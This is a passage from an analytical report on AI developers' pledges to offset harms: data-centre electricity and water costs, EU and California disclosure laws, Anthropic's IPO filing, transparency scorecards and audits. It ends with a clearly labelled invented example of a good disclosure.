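In the previous auction, held in December 2025, the monitor put data centres' share at $6.5 billion, including about $6.2 billion for data centres not yet built, as Utility Dive also reports. PJM's customers therefore face the problem in the last row of the table on a much larger scale.

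### Whether household bills have gone up or down

The monitor's figures are the strongest evidence of costs shifting to households, but they don't directly measure the effect on bills. Power Magazine notes that some suppliers don't pay the auction price for all their capacity because they own power plants or have long-term contracts. Data centres will also pay part of the extra cost. PJM (2026) adds that capacity is only a fraction of wholesale costs, which are part of a retail bill.

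Bloomberg found that wholesale electricity near data centres cost as much as 267% more than five years earlier. Willison quotes this figure when discussing Anthropic's promise in *Covering electricity price increases from our data centers*. The figure is a maximum, and a comparison over time can't separate the effect of data centres from that of fuel prices or inflation.

There is also evidence that growth in demand can lower rates. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle reported in 2025 that inflation-adjusted average prices tended to fall in states where demand had grown most since 2019 and rise where it had shrunk. This is consistent with the second row of the table.

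The White House's *President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (2026) lists savings from particular deals. For example, a utility group in Indiana expects its arrangements with Amazon and Google's parent company to return at least $1.4 billion to customers over 15 years. Most of these figures are projections from parties that want the projects to go ahead, and nobody can check them against actual bills yet.

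The two sets of findings are compatible. A grid with spare capacity can serve a new customer cheaply, but one that is short of capacity, as PJM is, has to build or pay more. PJM's forecast of peak demand rose by about 2,000 MW between the last two auctions, but Power Magazine reports that only 525 MW of new or upgraded capacity cleared in the latest one. The Berkeley study covered the years up to 2024, before PJM's higher capacity prices took effect. It also measured average prices for all customers, which can fall even while households pay more.

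### Special rates for very large users

Commissions can protect households by approving a separate rate, or tariff, for customers above a certain size. Such a tariff can charge a data centre directly for the equipment it needs, set a minimum payment even if it uses less power than planned, and require a deposit or guarantee in case the project fails. In the invented example, the data centre would pay the extra $250 million a year and the household would still pay $500, whether or not the data centre opened.

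Microsoft supports a proposed Wisconsin electricity rate for "Very Large Customers". OpenAI's *Stargate Community* (2026) reports that the company's partners in the state, Oracle and Vantage, have agreed to underwrite all the power infrastructure for their campus through a dedicated rate. An approved tariff is usually better protection than a company's promise, because the utility can enforce it and it applies equally to companies that promised nothing.

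A local tariff cannot prevent prices from rising in a regional auction, however. A data centre could pay its whole bill and still make capacity more expensive for everyone else. Bowring wants data centres to contract for their own power plants. Under his proposal, PJM would hold a separate auction for data centres that cannot do so, so that their demand would no longer affect the price households pay. He told Utility Dive that the companies cannot keep the promise they made at the White House under PJM's current rules.

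### What the companies promised in 2026

Microsoft's *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026), published on 13 January, contains five commitments on electricity, water, jobs, taxes and local training. Microsoft promises that its data centres won't increase residents' electricity prices, but the detailed terms are narrower. Microsoft will "ask utilities and public commissions to set our rates high enough" to cover the cost of serving its data centres, and will pay for improvements to transmission lines and substations. If a commission sets the rate too low, households will still pay more, even though Microsoft will have kept its promise to ask. Microsoft doesn't promise to compensate households for higher wholesale prices.

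Anthropic's *Covering electricity price increases*, published on 11 February, commits the company to paying for 100% of the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres, through its monthly electricity charges. The company will also try to bring new power plants online to match its demand. Where it hasn't done so, it will work with utilities and outside experts to "estimate and cover" the effect of its demand on prices.

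Anthropic could underestimate its effect on electricity prices if it only compares the PJM auction price with and without its own data centres. If demand is high enough to keep the price at the cap even without them, the estimated effect is zero. Every other company could report the same result for its own data centres, although together they raised the price a great deal. To avoid this, Anthropic would need to estimate the effect of all data centres and pay a share of the increase. It has not said whether it will.

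On 4 March, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a joint pledge with the White House. Anthropic did not sign, though Plautz (2026), in *Anthropic pledges to cover data center electricity costs*, described its own promise as similar to a draft of the agreement. Under the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), the companies agreed to:

- build, bring or buy new power supply for their data centres and pay its full cost
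- pay for all the new power delivery infrastructure their data centres require
- negotiate separate rates, and pay them "whether they use the electricity or not"
- hire and train local people
- make backup generators available, where possible, when power is scarce

These terms address most of the problem, because the auction price would not have to rise if each data centre arrived with enough new supply. But the pledge has no deadline, no method for calculating what a company owes, no auditor and no penalty. Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades* calls it non-regulatory. The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026) nevertheless presents it as a guarantee that data centres' energy needs will not increase household electricity costs.

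In July, 23 governors, more than 150 electricity sellers and 29 data-centre developers joined the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), according to MeriTalk. This could make a difference because utilities propose the rates that data centres pay, and governors have some influence over the commissions that approve them. However, in an addendum to the pledge, the governors promised only to implement the principles "to the greatest extent possible".

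| Promise | Who calculates the amount | What could make it binding | Payments and filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Utilities and state commissions | An approved rate or a signed contract | Supports a new rate in Wisconsin; is funding over $25 million of water and sewer works in Virginia |
| Anthropic | Anthropic, with utilities and outside experts | Utility contracts for grid upgrades; nothing named for price effects | No amount given |
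| White House pledge | Nobody named | Only separate rates and contracts | Deals between utilities and individual companies in several states |
| OpenAI in Ohio | Not stated for grid costs; OpenAI set its own community fund | Utility contracts and an agreement with the county | $40 million promised; the county agreement was still a draft in November |

The companies' own promises also depend on who owns the building. Microsoft's promise covers data centres that it builds, owns and operates. Anthropic makes its commitments directly where it develops data centres with partners, but where it rents space in existing ones it is only "exploring further ways" to address its effect on prices. OpenAI made a similar exception in November. These exceptions matter because Anthropic and OpenAI have relied heavily on rented computing. A rented data centre is still covered if the landlord makes the same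 promise, and OpenAI points out that Microsoft's commitments apply to the campuses Microsoft builds for it.

### OpenAI's project in Pike County, Ohio

In August 2026, OpenAI agreed to lease most of a planned campus at a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County. The developer, SB Energy, will build, own and operate the campus under a 20-year lease. OpenAI expects to use about 8 GW of computing capacity there, with the first 800 MW available in 2028.

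OpenAI says that SB Energy will pay for all the transmission lines and grid upgrades the Ohio campus needs, at no cost to other customers in the region. The first phase will mainly use existing infrastructure, but later phases will need new power plants, including gas plants. Ohio is in the PJM electricity market, so if those plants are late, the campus could raise capacity prices across 13 states. OpenAI's terms for the project do not include compensation for such increases.

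OpenAI has added $40 million to a community fund to which SB Energy had already promised $40 million. Residents are to help choose what the fund pays for, such as schools, health care or housing. OpenAI's contribution is worth about $1,500 for each of the county's roughly 27,000 people, but it is small compared with the project. Nvidia alone is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy as part of the deal.

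OpenAI also describes the package as "more than $160 million in benefits" for the county and for Ohio residents. More than half of this, $84 million, is credits for Codex, OpenAI's programming product, at $100 for each eligible student in the state. The total assumes that every eligible student claims the credits, which probably cost OpenAI less than their face value. For question 6d, the credits are a benefit claim, while the community fund is closer to compensation because improving school equipment doesn't reduce residents' electricity bills.

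Local taxes involve much larger sums. Pike County (2026) published a draft of its proposed terms with SB Energy on 18 November and asked residents to comment. SB Energy would pay $1.5 billion if it completes all 17 buildings, and in exchange each building would be exempt from real property tax for 15 years. To judge whether this is a good deal, residents need to know how much tax would otherwise be due on the buildings. A further $300 million depends on an exemption from sales tax on construction materials. The draft also mentions yearly payments to a local foundation, but says this funding "has not been agreed to".

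The first $10 million would be due within five business days of signing. WKKJ's *Public Benefits Being Negotiated from Piketon-Area Massive Data Center Development* (2026) reported on 29 November that the talks were still going on. Microsoft has promised not to ask local governments for lower property tax rates when it proposes a data centre.

On 5 November, OpenAI extended its promises to future American campuses. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026) reports that OpenAI will provide financial guarantees before major spending begins, to protect other customers if it delays, shrinks or cancels a project. These guarantees address the worst case in the invented example. OpenAI will also publish each site's water and electricity use and avoid most confidentiality agreements with public officials. But these terms apply to campuses that OpenAI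 owns and operates, and SB Energy will own and operate the one in Pike County, so residents there have to rely on OpenAI's separate promises for Ohio and on whatever the county negotiates.

Some of the smaller promises are easier to check. OpenAI reported a $4.8 million grant for free school meals in Effingham County, Georgia, enough to cover all 14,000 students. OpenAI and SB Energy have also committed $6 million to childcare in Pike County.

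### Local water use

Water raises the same two problems as electricity. A town may need bigger pipes and treatment works, and it could spread the cost over every household. The data centre may also draw on a supply that is already short.

Microsoft provides the best examples of developers paying for infrastructure. It is funding more than $25 million of water and sewer improvements near its data centre in Leesburg, Virginia. Microsoft's leaflet *Building Community-First Infrastructure* (2026) adds that the company helped to fund a water tower and underground storage in West Des Moines, Iowa. In Quincy, Washington, where groundwater was already under pressure, the company worked with the city to build a plant that treats cooling water for reuse.

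Closed-loop cooling addresses water scarcity by recirculating the same liquid, whereas older designs evaporate water continuously. Microsoft says its newest data centres need no drinking water for cooling. OpenAI quotes the mayor of Abilene, Texas, as saying that the company's campus there will use half as much water in a year as the city uses in a day. OpenAI expects its Pike County site, after the initial filling, to use about as much water as an office building with the same number of people. If these figures are right, cooling at such sites will put little strain on a town's water supply.

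However, these claims are forecasts and statements from companies and their supporters, and neither Microsoft nor OpenAI cites an independent measurement. OpenAI also says the Ohio campus will use much less water than the old uranium plant did. This comparison is flattering, because what matters to residents is the increase over the site's current water use. The office-building estimate also excludes water for the new power plants. OpenAI's researchers found in December that power plants account for nearly all the water used for a typical query, though those plants may be far from the data centre.

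Microsoft's other main promise is to return more water to each water district than it withdraws there. It compares repairing leaks in town pipes to paying into a current account, because the water is available at once, and restoring wetlands to saving for later. A town in a drought needs water at once, so Microsoft could report the two kinds of project separately. It could also report water use in the driest month, since a yearly total can hide a shortage in a single month. Microsoft has promised to publish water use for each data-centre region, which is less precise than OpenAI's promise to report by site.

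### The November 2026 ballot measures

On 3 November, residents in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*). They approved five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review of certain developments.

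*Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists worries about electricity, water, land and noise. The companies' promises largely address the same issues, so the voting results suggest that many residents didn't believe the promises or didn't think they went far enough. In Ohio, Ashville voters rejected an outline of terms for the village's negotiations with a data-centre company. Perry voters required developers of very large data centres to provide financial guarantees to get certain tax incentives. Grove City adopted enforceable standards for a development's effects on the community.

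The votes do not prove that data centres have raised bills or drained wells. Residents were often voting on projects that did not exist yet, and some may have opposed them because they disliked AI or wanted to keep farmland. The 41 contests were also not a representative sample, since measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have organised, and 21 were in Ohio. Nine of the contests were non-binding. A Bowling Green State University poll, which gives a broader picture of opinion in Ohio, found that 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

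OpenAI published its promises for future campuses two days after the vote. The company said it had been working on them before the vote (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI says it will protect local resources and report on the impact*). That is plausible, because it had made similar promises in January. But residents had had ten months to hear the January promises, and most of the terms they could have enforced were still missing.

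### The six tests for one data centre

| Test | Microsoft | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Strong for electricity and water; weak for AI training | Strong: covers grid costs and price effects | Strong for grid costs and cooling; weak for student credits |
| Scale | No total | No total | $40 million beside an 8 GW campus |
| Additionality | Depends on what commissions would have required | High for price effects, if it pays | Uncertain for grid costs; probably high for the fund |
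| Result | Some water works; no effect on bills shown | None reported | Small grants; no effect on bills shown |
| Checkability | Good where rates are public | Weak without a method for price effects | Promising, if the yearly reports appear |
| Continuity | Regional water data promised | Updates promised, with no set measures | Yearly site reports promised |

Additionality works differently here than for clean power, because it depends on what regulators already require. If a commission already makes large users pay for their own lines, a company's promise to do so adds no new commitment. The promise adds something where the rules are weaker, or where it helps persuade a commission to strengthen them. Anthropic's promise to cover price effects would add the most, because no ordinary electricity rate includes such a payment.

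Microsoft reports that the share of Quincy residents in poverty fell from 29.4% in 2013 to 13.1% in 2023, and attributes this to its data centres. They surely helped, since county property tax revenue more than tripled over two decades. But poverty may also have fallen in similar farming towns without data centres. Microsoft doesn't compare Quincy with any of them, so its figures don't show how much of the fall the data centres caused.

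A company could settle many of these doubts by publishing a short account for each site. The account would give the cost of the new lines, plants and pipes, how much of it the company has paid, the minimum the company owes if it leaves early, and a link to the rate or contract filed with the state commission. The company could also ask the grid's independent monitor to calculate how the site affects electricity prices, and then pay whatever share the monitor assigns to it.

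## Legal duties, scorecards and audits that check company claims

Most of the figures developers publish about jobs, training and emissions come from their own staff, and the OECD publishes developers' answers without verifying them. Outsiders check some of this information. Regulators can demand documents and punish companies for false ones, academics can grade companies on what they publish, and auditors can compare figures with the underlying records. But most of the legal duties and audits concern energy and emissions, and much less checking covers research or social programmes.

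### Energy records under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, applies to companies that provide general-purpose models in the EU, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since August 2025, these companies have had to keep technical documentation for each new model, including its known or estimated energy consumption. A provider that doesn't know the figure can estimate it from the computing resources used, according to *Energy and resource efficiency*, a guidance page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

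Such an estimate is simple to make. Suppose a developer trains a model for 60 days on 10,000 chips that draw 1 kW each, and that cooling and other overheads add 20%. Training then takes about 17,300 MWh (10,000 kW × 1,440 hours × 1.2). The estimate leaves out experiments and failed training runs unless the developer adds them. The Act's list leaves out carbon and water. Developers of free, open-source models don't have to keep this documentation unless the model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risks.

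Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with their legal duties. The code includes a form for recording a model's energy use, but the public has no right to see it. Under the code's transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025), the Commission's AI Office and national authorities receive the information only if they request it. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary, and the recipients must keep the information confidential. The code encourages developers to consider publishing the information but doesn't require it.

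Annex XII of the *EU AI Act* lists the information developers must give directly to businesses that build products on their models, such as a model's intended tasks and release date. The list doesn't include energy use, so a bank that wanted to choose the more efficient of two models would have to rely on whatever their developers chose to publish.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and restrict its sale. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incorrect or misleading information. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million. A developer therefore risks much more by giving a false energy figure in this documentation than in an OECD report, though the Commission has to request the document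 before it can find the error.

None of these powers obliges a developer to use less energy. The European Commission explains that developers of the most capable models must "assess and mitigate systemic risks", but the four risks they must always consider under the code do not include job losses or emissions. The four are loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

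A public energy label may follow. In April 2026, the Commission asked developers for evidence to help it design one, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026). Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the questions covered access to data and the choice of performance indicators, and that the AI Office will publish only an aggregated summary of the replies. MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system* notes that the Commission lacks a legal basis for a label under the AI Act. A compulsory label would therefore probably need a new law.

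### Data centres in Europe and emissions in California

The EU collects more detailed environmental data under its Energy Efficiency Directive. Every year, operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of computing equipment, which is small by AI standards, must report each site's electricity and water use, waste heat and share of renewable energy. They must also publish this information, except for trade secrets. In the Commission's own database, the public can see only totals for each country and for the EU.

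These figures cover everything a data centre does. If a site runs both email and AI, regulators can see that its electricity use has doubled but not which service caused the increase. The rules also apply only to data centres in the EU, but a European company may well be using a model that its developer trained in Texas.

California's climate disclosure law, SB 253, requires American businesses with annual revenue above $1 billion that operate in the state to publish their company-wide emissions, whether or not they are publicly traded. That should include OpenAI and Anthropic as well as Microsoft and Google. Business groups have challenged the law in court. The state's regulator, the California Air Resources Board, set 10 August 2026 as the first reporting deadline, which covers companies' direct emissions and those from the energy they buy.

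From 2027, the law also requires companies to report emissions from their suppliers and from customers' use of their products. This matters most for developers that rent computing power, because they may count the electricity behind it as a supplier's emissions, so their first reports could leave out most of their AI's footprint. The maximum penalty is $500,000 a year, which is trivial for companies of this size.

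The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive comes closest to the OECD's question 6d. It requires large companies to describe what they are doing about the environmental and social harms they judge to be material, and the resources behind their main actions. But the EU narrowed the directive in 2026, and American parent companies will not have to report under it until 2029.

| Law | What companies report | Who sees it | Money spent on reducing harm |
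|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Energy used by a model | Regulators, on request | Not required |
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | Energy, water and waste heat at each data centre | Regulators; the public sees totals | Not required |
| California's SB 253 | Emissions of the whole company | The public | Not required |
| EU Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive | Material harms and the company's response | The public | Required for main actions |

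Legislators have good reasons to start with footprints. Energy and emissions have units, meters and established accounting methods, whereas two companies could classify the same engineer's salary differently, one as efficiency research and the other as ordinary product development. A footprint also shows whether the harm is growing, which a spending total doesn't. But a company can comply with the first three laws without saying whether it has spent anything to reduce its emissions, and none of the three covers jobs.

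### What Anthropic told investors

Securities law covers a much wider range of subjects. Before a company sells shares to the American public, it must publish a prospectus containing material information, meaning information that a reasonable investor would consider important. Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and listed its shares the following month.

The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing runs to 69,800 words, about 30% of the document. In the Fortune opinion piece *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) points out that harms such as job displacement appear there as possible costs to Anthropic. The company mentions overreliance on AI once and doesn't mention the loss of workers' skills. Chakravorti wants Anthropic to publish a second document about the harms to everyone else. He would base it partly on a register of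 AI harms that he created, so he isn't a neutral judge of what the filing omits, but he is right that a prospectus serves investors.

A prospectus has no standard line for research or spending on harm to workers or the environment. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), an Associated Press article about how Anthropic's prospectus treats its public mission, mentions pledges of shares and of the founders' wealth, but no sum spent on either kind of harm. The clearest figure is the $200 million for research on AI's effects on work, a commitment Anthropic announced separately.

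The $200 million is probably too small to matter to most investors. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had committed to buying $895.4 billion of computing power. The $200 million equals 1.2% of that quarter's revenue and about 0.02% of the computing commitments. Anthropic could include it in its general research costs without misleading investors about its finances. Securities law is therefore a poor way to find out about such programmes, even when they are large by the standards of academic research.

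Anthropic's pledge of shares is large enough to interest investors. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. The Associated Press put Anthropic's value at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. At that value, 5% would be worth about $87 billion, over 400 times the research commitment.

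It is too early to count this money under question 6d. Anthropic gives AI's effects on the labour market as one example of what the fund might address, but the fund could also spend the money on projects that spread AI's benefits. The fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic, so Anthropic controls the shares until the fund gives something away. A useful disclosure would state how much the fund has paid out, to whom and for what.

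### The duties of a public benefit corporation

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must therefore balance three things: stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people "materially affected by our conduct", and the company's stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. People who lose work because of Claude would seem to be among those materially affected.

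That person can't enforce the duty, though. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue over how directors strike this balance. The state also requires the company to give stockholders a statement at least every two years on its goals, the standards it uses to measure progress and the results. The directors choose those standards, and the law doesn't require an outsider to check the statement. Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic's governance structure gives it wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

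Anthropic has gone beyond the minimum by promising a public report every year. The first, *Public Benefit Report* (2026), promises "concrete proof of our progress" and ends with comments from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that elects most of the company's directors. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic's performance, so their comments provide some independent scrutiny, though not an audit.

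The report has five parts, on technical safety problems, safe practices across the industry, democracy, prosperity and sharing AI's benefits. None has the environment or job losses in its title. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, gives examples such as faster reports on an Ebola outbreak and a new way to design proteins. These may be very valuable, but they would belong under the OECD's question about benefits. Chakravorti says the company's disclosures about public benefit describe effort, not results.

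### Liability for misleading investors

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reviews filings but does not guarantee that they are true. Anthropic's prospectus carries the standard warning that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document. Anthropic can revise the prospectus until the sale, and by 17 November it had filed its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

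The main incentive for accuracy is the threat of lawsuits. If a prospectus misstates a material fact or omits one needed to avoid misleading investors, people who bought the shares can sue the company for their losses without proving that it meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sold the shares may also be liable unless they show they investigated properly. For statements elsewhere, such as in a sustainability report, investors generally have to show that the company knew its claim was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

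Securities law protects investors against some false claims about reducing harm. Suppose a developer tells investors that it has contracts for enough clean power to run all its data centres, when it has only half. Investors could lose a lot of money if construction stops, so they would have a strong case. But if the developer says it has paid researchers $200 million when it has paid $20 million, a court might decide that the difference was too small to affect the share price. Courts also tend to dismiss lawsuits over vague promises, such as a commitment to benefit humanity, because nobody can prove such promises false.

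Liability can also make companies say less. Anthropic warns investors that its public statements about AI's risks "may be used against us in litigation", as Chakravorti notes. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against publishing a disappointing result from a training programme. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, expects the opposite on balance. He told Ortutay that listed companies get more questions and answer them partly to win investors' trust. That may be true of subjects that affect profits, but few investors are likely to ask how many trainees found work.

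### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Academic scorecards cover companies and subjects that the law leaves out, and their results are public. The best known is an annual index of how much AI developers disclose about their main models. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), graded 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build a model, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use and effects.

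The researchers approached 23 companies, seven of which submitted reports. The researchers compiled reports on six others from public information, with help from an AI agent. Microsoft declined to take part and has no score. Two researchers graded each answer independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, and their responses raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

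| Group | Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

The average across the 13 companies was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has deteriorated, but they also made the test harder. They kept only nine of the previous indicators unchanged, introduced 55 new ones and added companies. Some of the decline is real, however. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that training its model had used between 570,000 and 760,000 kWh of electricity and caused between 2 and 300 tonnes of emissions. The emissions range was too wide to be much use, but in 2025 the company published neither figure.

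The three indicators of environmental harm cover the energy use, carbon emissions and water use of a model's final training run. IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing the resources used to build its model, including those for these three indicators. Mistral and Midjourney earned none, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned no more than three each. The only detail about these resources that a large majority of companies disclosed was the name of their computing provider.

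Mistral received its zero even though it had published a life-cycle assessment that included training. That study covered Mistral Large 2, whereas Wan and colleagues graded a newer model, Mistral Medium 3. The zero is correct because buyers of the newer model had no such figures, but it doesn't mean that Mistral had never measured its environmental impact. Google's measurements of a typical prompt don't count towards these three indicators either, because they exclude training.

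A developer can get a point for energy without publishing a number if it says that it lacks the information and names the company that has it. This is fair to developers that rent data centres, but readers need to look at the developer's answer as well as its score.

The indicators on society are mostly about who uses a model. Seven of them make up a group called "Impact", which covers products, numbers of users, the largest business and government customers, and any assessment of the model's benefits. None of the seven covers lost jobs or lower wages. Companies get credit on a separate indicator for publishing a representative dataset of what people use the model for, which economists could use to study such effects. Wan and colleagues found that usage and economic impact were among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

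### Grades for the White House commitments

In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The seventh commitment, to prioritise research on the societal risks of AI, seems very close to question 6d. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) graded all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using documents the companies had published by the end of 2024.

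OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was 53%. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft all scored at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting their model files from theft, averaging 17%.

A high score doesn't imply that a company studied job losses or its use of electricity or water. Wang and colleagues took their indicators from the wording of the commitments. For research on societal risks, the four indicators were whether a company empowered its trust and safety teams, advanced AI safety research, advanced privacy and protected children.

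Under the eighth commitment, on society's greatest challenges, companies get credit for supporting AI research that could help with problems such as climate change, and for helping students and workers to "prosper from the benefits of AI". Climate research and worker training both count as benefits here, as they do in the G7's code of conduct.

Both scorecards grade what companies disclose, which can differ from what they do. A company might lose points because it never wrote about its excellent retraining scheme, or gain a point for publishing its water use even if that use had tripled. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have kept promises without publishing the evidence, and that most of the commitments didn't require them to publish anything. The researchers used only the companies' own documents, so a newspaper investigation that contradicted a company's account would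 not have changed its grade.

They recommend that companies report within six months what they have done about each commitment and say whether they would have done it anyway. Neither set of grades can apply this additionality test. Scorecards are better at showing what companies fail to disclose. If IBM can publish the energy used to train a model, its competitors need a good reason not to.

### What auditors check

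Auditors can see records that the public can't. They usually end an audit of a sustainability report with a short statement expressing one of two levels of confidence, called limited and reasonable assurance.

| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Interviews staff, compares figures with earlier years and follows up anything odd | Also tests the company's controls and traces samples back to bills and meters |
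| Conclusion | Nothing the auditor saw suggests that the figures are materially wrong | In the auditor's opinion, the figures are materially correct |
| Comparable to | A review of quarterly accounts | An audit of annual accounts |

Suppose a company reports that its data centres used 37 million MWh of electricity. An auditor providing either limited or reasonable assurance would probably notice if the total had halved while the number of servers doubled. Reasonable assurance costs more because the auditor also traces samples back to utility bills, which gives a much better chance of discovering that staff left out a few sites.

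Neither level includes a check on whether the company chose the most informative measure. An auditor could approve both Microsoft's location-based and market-based emissions figures, even though they differ widely, because the auditor's job is to check that the company applied each method correctly.

Microsoft and Google both obtain limited assurance from outside accounting firms for selected environmental figures, mainly emissions, energy and water. A report may contain hundreds of other claims that the auditor never examined. For example, no independent party has verified Google's estimates of energy per prompt. Two consultancies reviewed Mistral's life-cycle assessment, but a technical review of a study's method does not check a company's records as an audit does.

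SB 253 will extend assurance to more emissions figures. The law provides for limited assurance of a company's direct emissions and those from purchased energy, rising to reasonable assurance in 2030, although the regulator did not require assurance for the first reports.

Companies seldom get independent assurance for research or social programmes. A lack of auditing rules is no longer a good explanation, because a new international standard, ISSA 5000, covers social as well as environmental subjects for reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. But auditors still need clear definitions to check claims against. Without a definition of "trained", an auditor couldn't tell whether Microsoft's total of 14 million people trained is right. Partner charities may also hold the enrolment records.

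Research is even harder to audit. An auditor can confirm that a company paid for a study and that the study exists, but isn't qualified to judge whether its economics is sound. That job, like measuring the effect of a training course, belongs to other economists, who need the data and the freedom to publish criticism.

Payments are the easiest part of these programmes to check. An auditor could compare Anthropic's research grants with its bank records, or separate the cash from the software in Microsoft's $4 billion training pledge. Such an audit would cost very little compared with the programmes, but the companies have less reason to pay for one while no law requires it.

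## The cases compared, and a model answer

Auditing every payment would still not settle most of the six tests. The table shows the results of all six for each of the five kinds of activity. The evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI for economic research, Microsoft for training and clean power, Google and Mistral for footprint measurement, and Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI for community payments.

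| Test | Economic research | Worker training | Footprint measurement | Clean power | Community payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Yes: studies who may lose work | Partly: teaches AI skills to anyone | Yes: measures AI's own footprint | Yes: targets data centres' emissions | Yes: targets neighbours' costs |
| Scale | Mixed: $200 million pledged at Anthropic, far less at OpenAI | Mixed: millions of people, little money for each | Small: one product or one model | Large for power, small for carbon removal | Unclear: few totals |
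| Additionality | Yes for usage data; unknown for most grants | Not shown: no comparison group | Yes for measuring; no for most efficiency gains | Yes for early carbon removal; doubtful for many power contracts | Depends on what regulators already require |
| Result | Not shown: useful data, no harm reduced | Not shown: counts of people trained | Not shown: less energy per prompt, more in total | Not shown: emissions still rising | Not shown: some works built, no effect on bills |
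| Checkability | Partly: open data, closed conversations | Poor: "trained" has no definition | Partly: published methods, closed records | Good for emissions; poor for single contracts | Good for public rates; poor for price effects |
| Continuity | Partly: regular, but methods change | Poor: targets change | Poor: one or two dates | Good: same measures since 2020 | Too early to tell |

### Which tests the companies pass

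Companies do best on relevance, but their actual answers to question 6d were less relevant than the table suggests because some mixed in benefits or left out the company's most relevant work.

No company passes the result test. Some can point to useful data, new power plants or a water tower, but none has shown that its spending reduced any harm. This is partly because most of the community promises are less than a year old. But Microsoft has been training people for years and still hasn't published outcomes for most of them or a plan to measure outcomes.

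The passes on additionality are less impressive than they look, because they rest on circumstances that readers can work out for themselves, not on evidence the companies collected. Only Anthropic could have released data on how people use Claude, and hardly anyone else was buying carbon removal in 2025. When additionality isn't clear from the circumstances, as with a training course or a wind farm that had other possible buyers, the companies provide almost no evidence for it.

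Environmental claims are easier to check than social ones mainly when they are about totals, such as a company's yearly emissions. This advantage mostly disappears when a company claims its spending reduced a harm. Microsoft's estimate of the emissions it avoided depends on assumptions about other buyers of clean power, and nobody can observe what would have happened without Microsoft's contracts. A company that offers training can assign places at random, so social programmes could produce better evidence of their effects than clean power does, but they don't at present because the companies haven't run the trials.

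### A model answer from an invented developer

Torvane AI is an invented developer with revenue of $20 billion and research spending of $4 billion. All the names and figures in its answer to question 6d for 2026 are invented too:

> Our customer-service product lets call centres employ fewer people. In 2026 we spent $12 million in cash, equal to 0.3% of our research spending, on retraining call-centre workers who had lost their jobs, up from $8 million in 2025. In 2025, 4,000 of these workers applied for 2,000 places, and we chose by lottery. A year later, 61% of those who won a place were in work, against 55% of those who did not. Last year we reported a difference of 4 percentage points for the 2024 applicants. Economists at Eastmoor University made both comparisons, hold the data and may publish without our approval. Our models used 2.6 million MWh of electricity in 2026, up from 2 million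 in 2025. We missed our target of staying below 2.3 million because customers ran far more agent tasks than we expected. We spent $6 million on efficiency research and cut the energy per standard task by 20%, though we would probably have done much of this work anyway to save money. Pell & Marsh, an accounting firm, gave limited assurance on our spending and total electricity use, but nobody outside the company has checked the 20% figure. In 2027 we plan to compare courses in AI skills with courses for jobs less exposed to AI. We have budgeted $15 million for this but have not signed any contracts.

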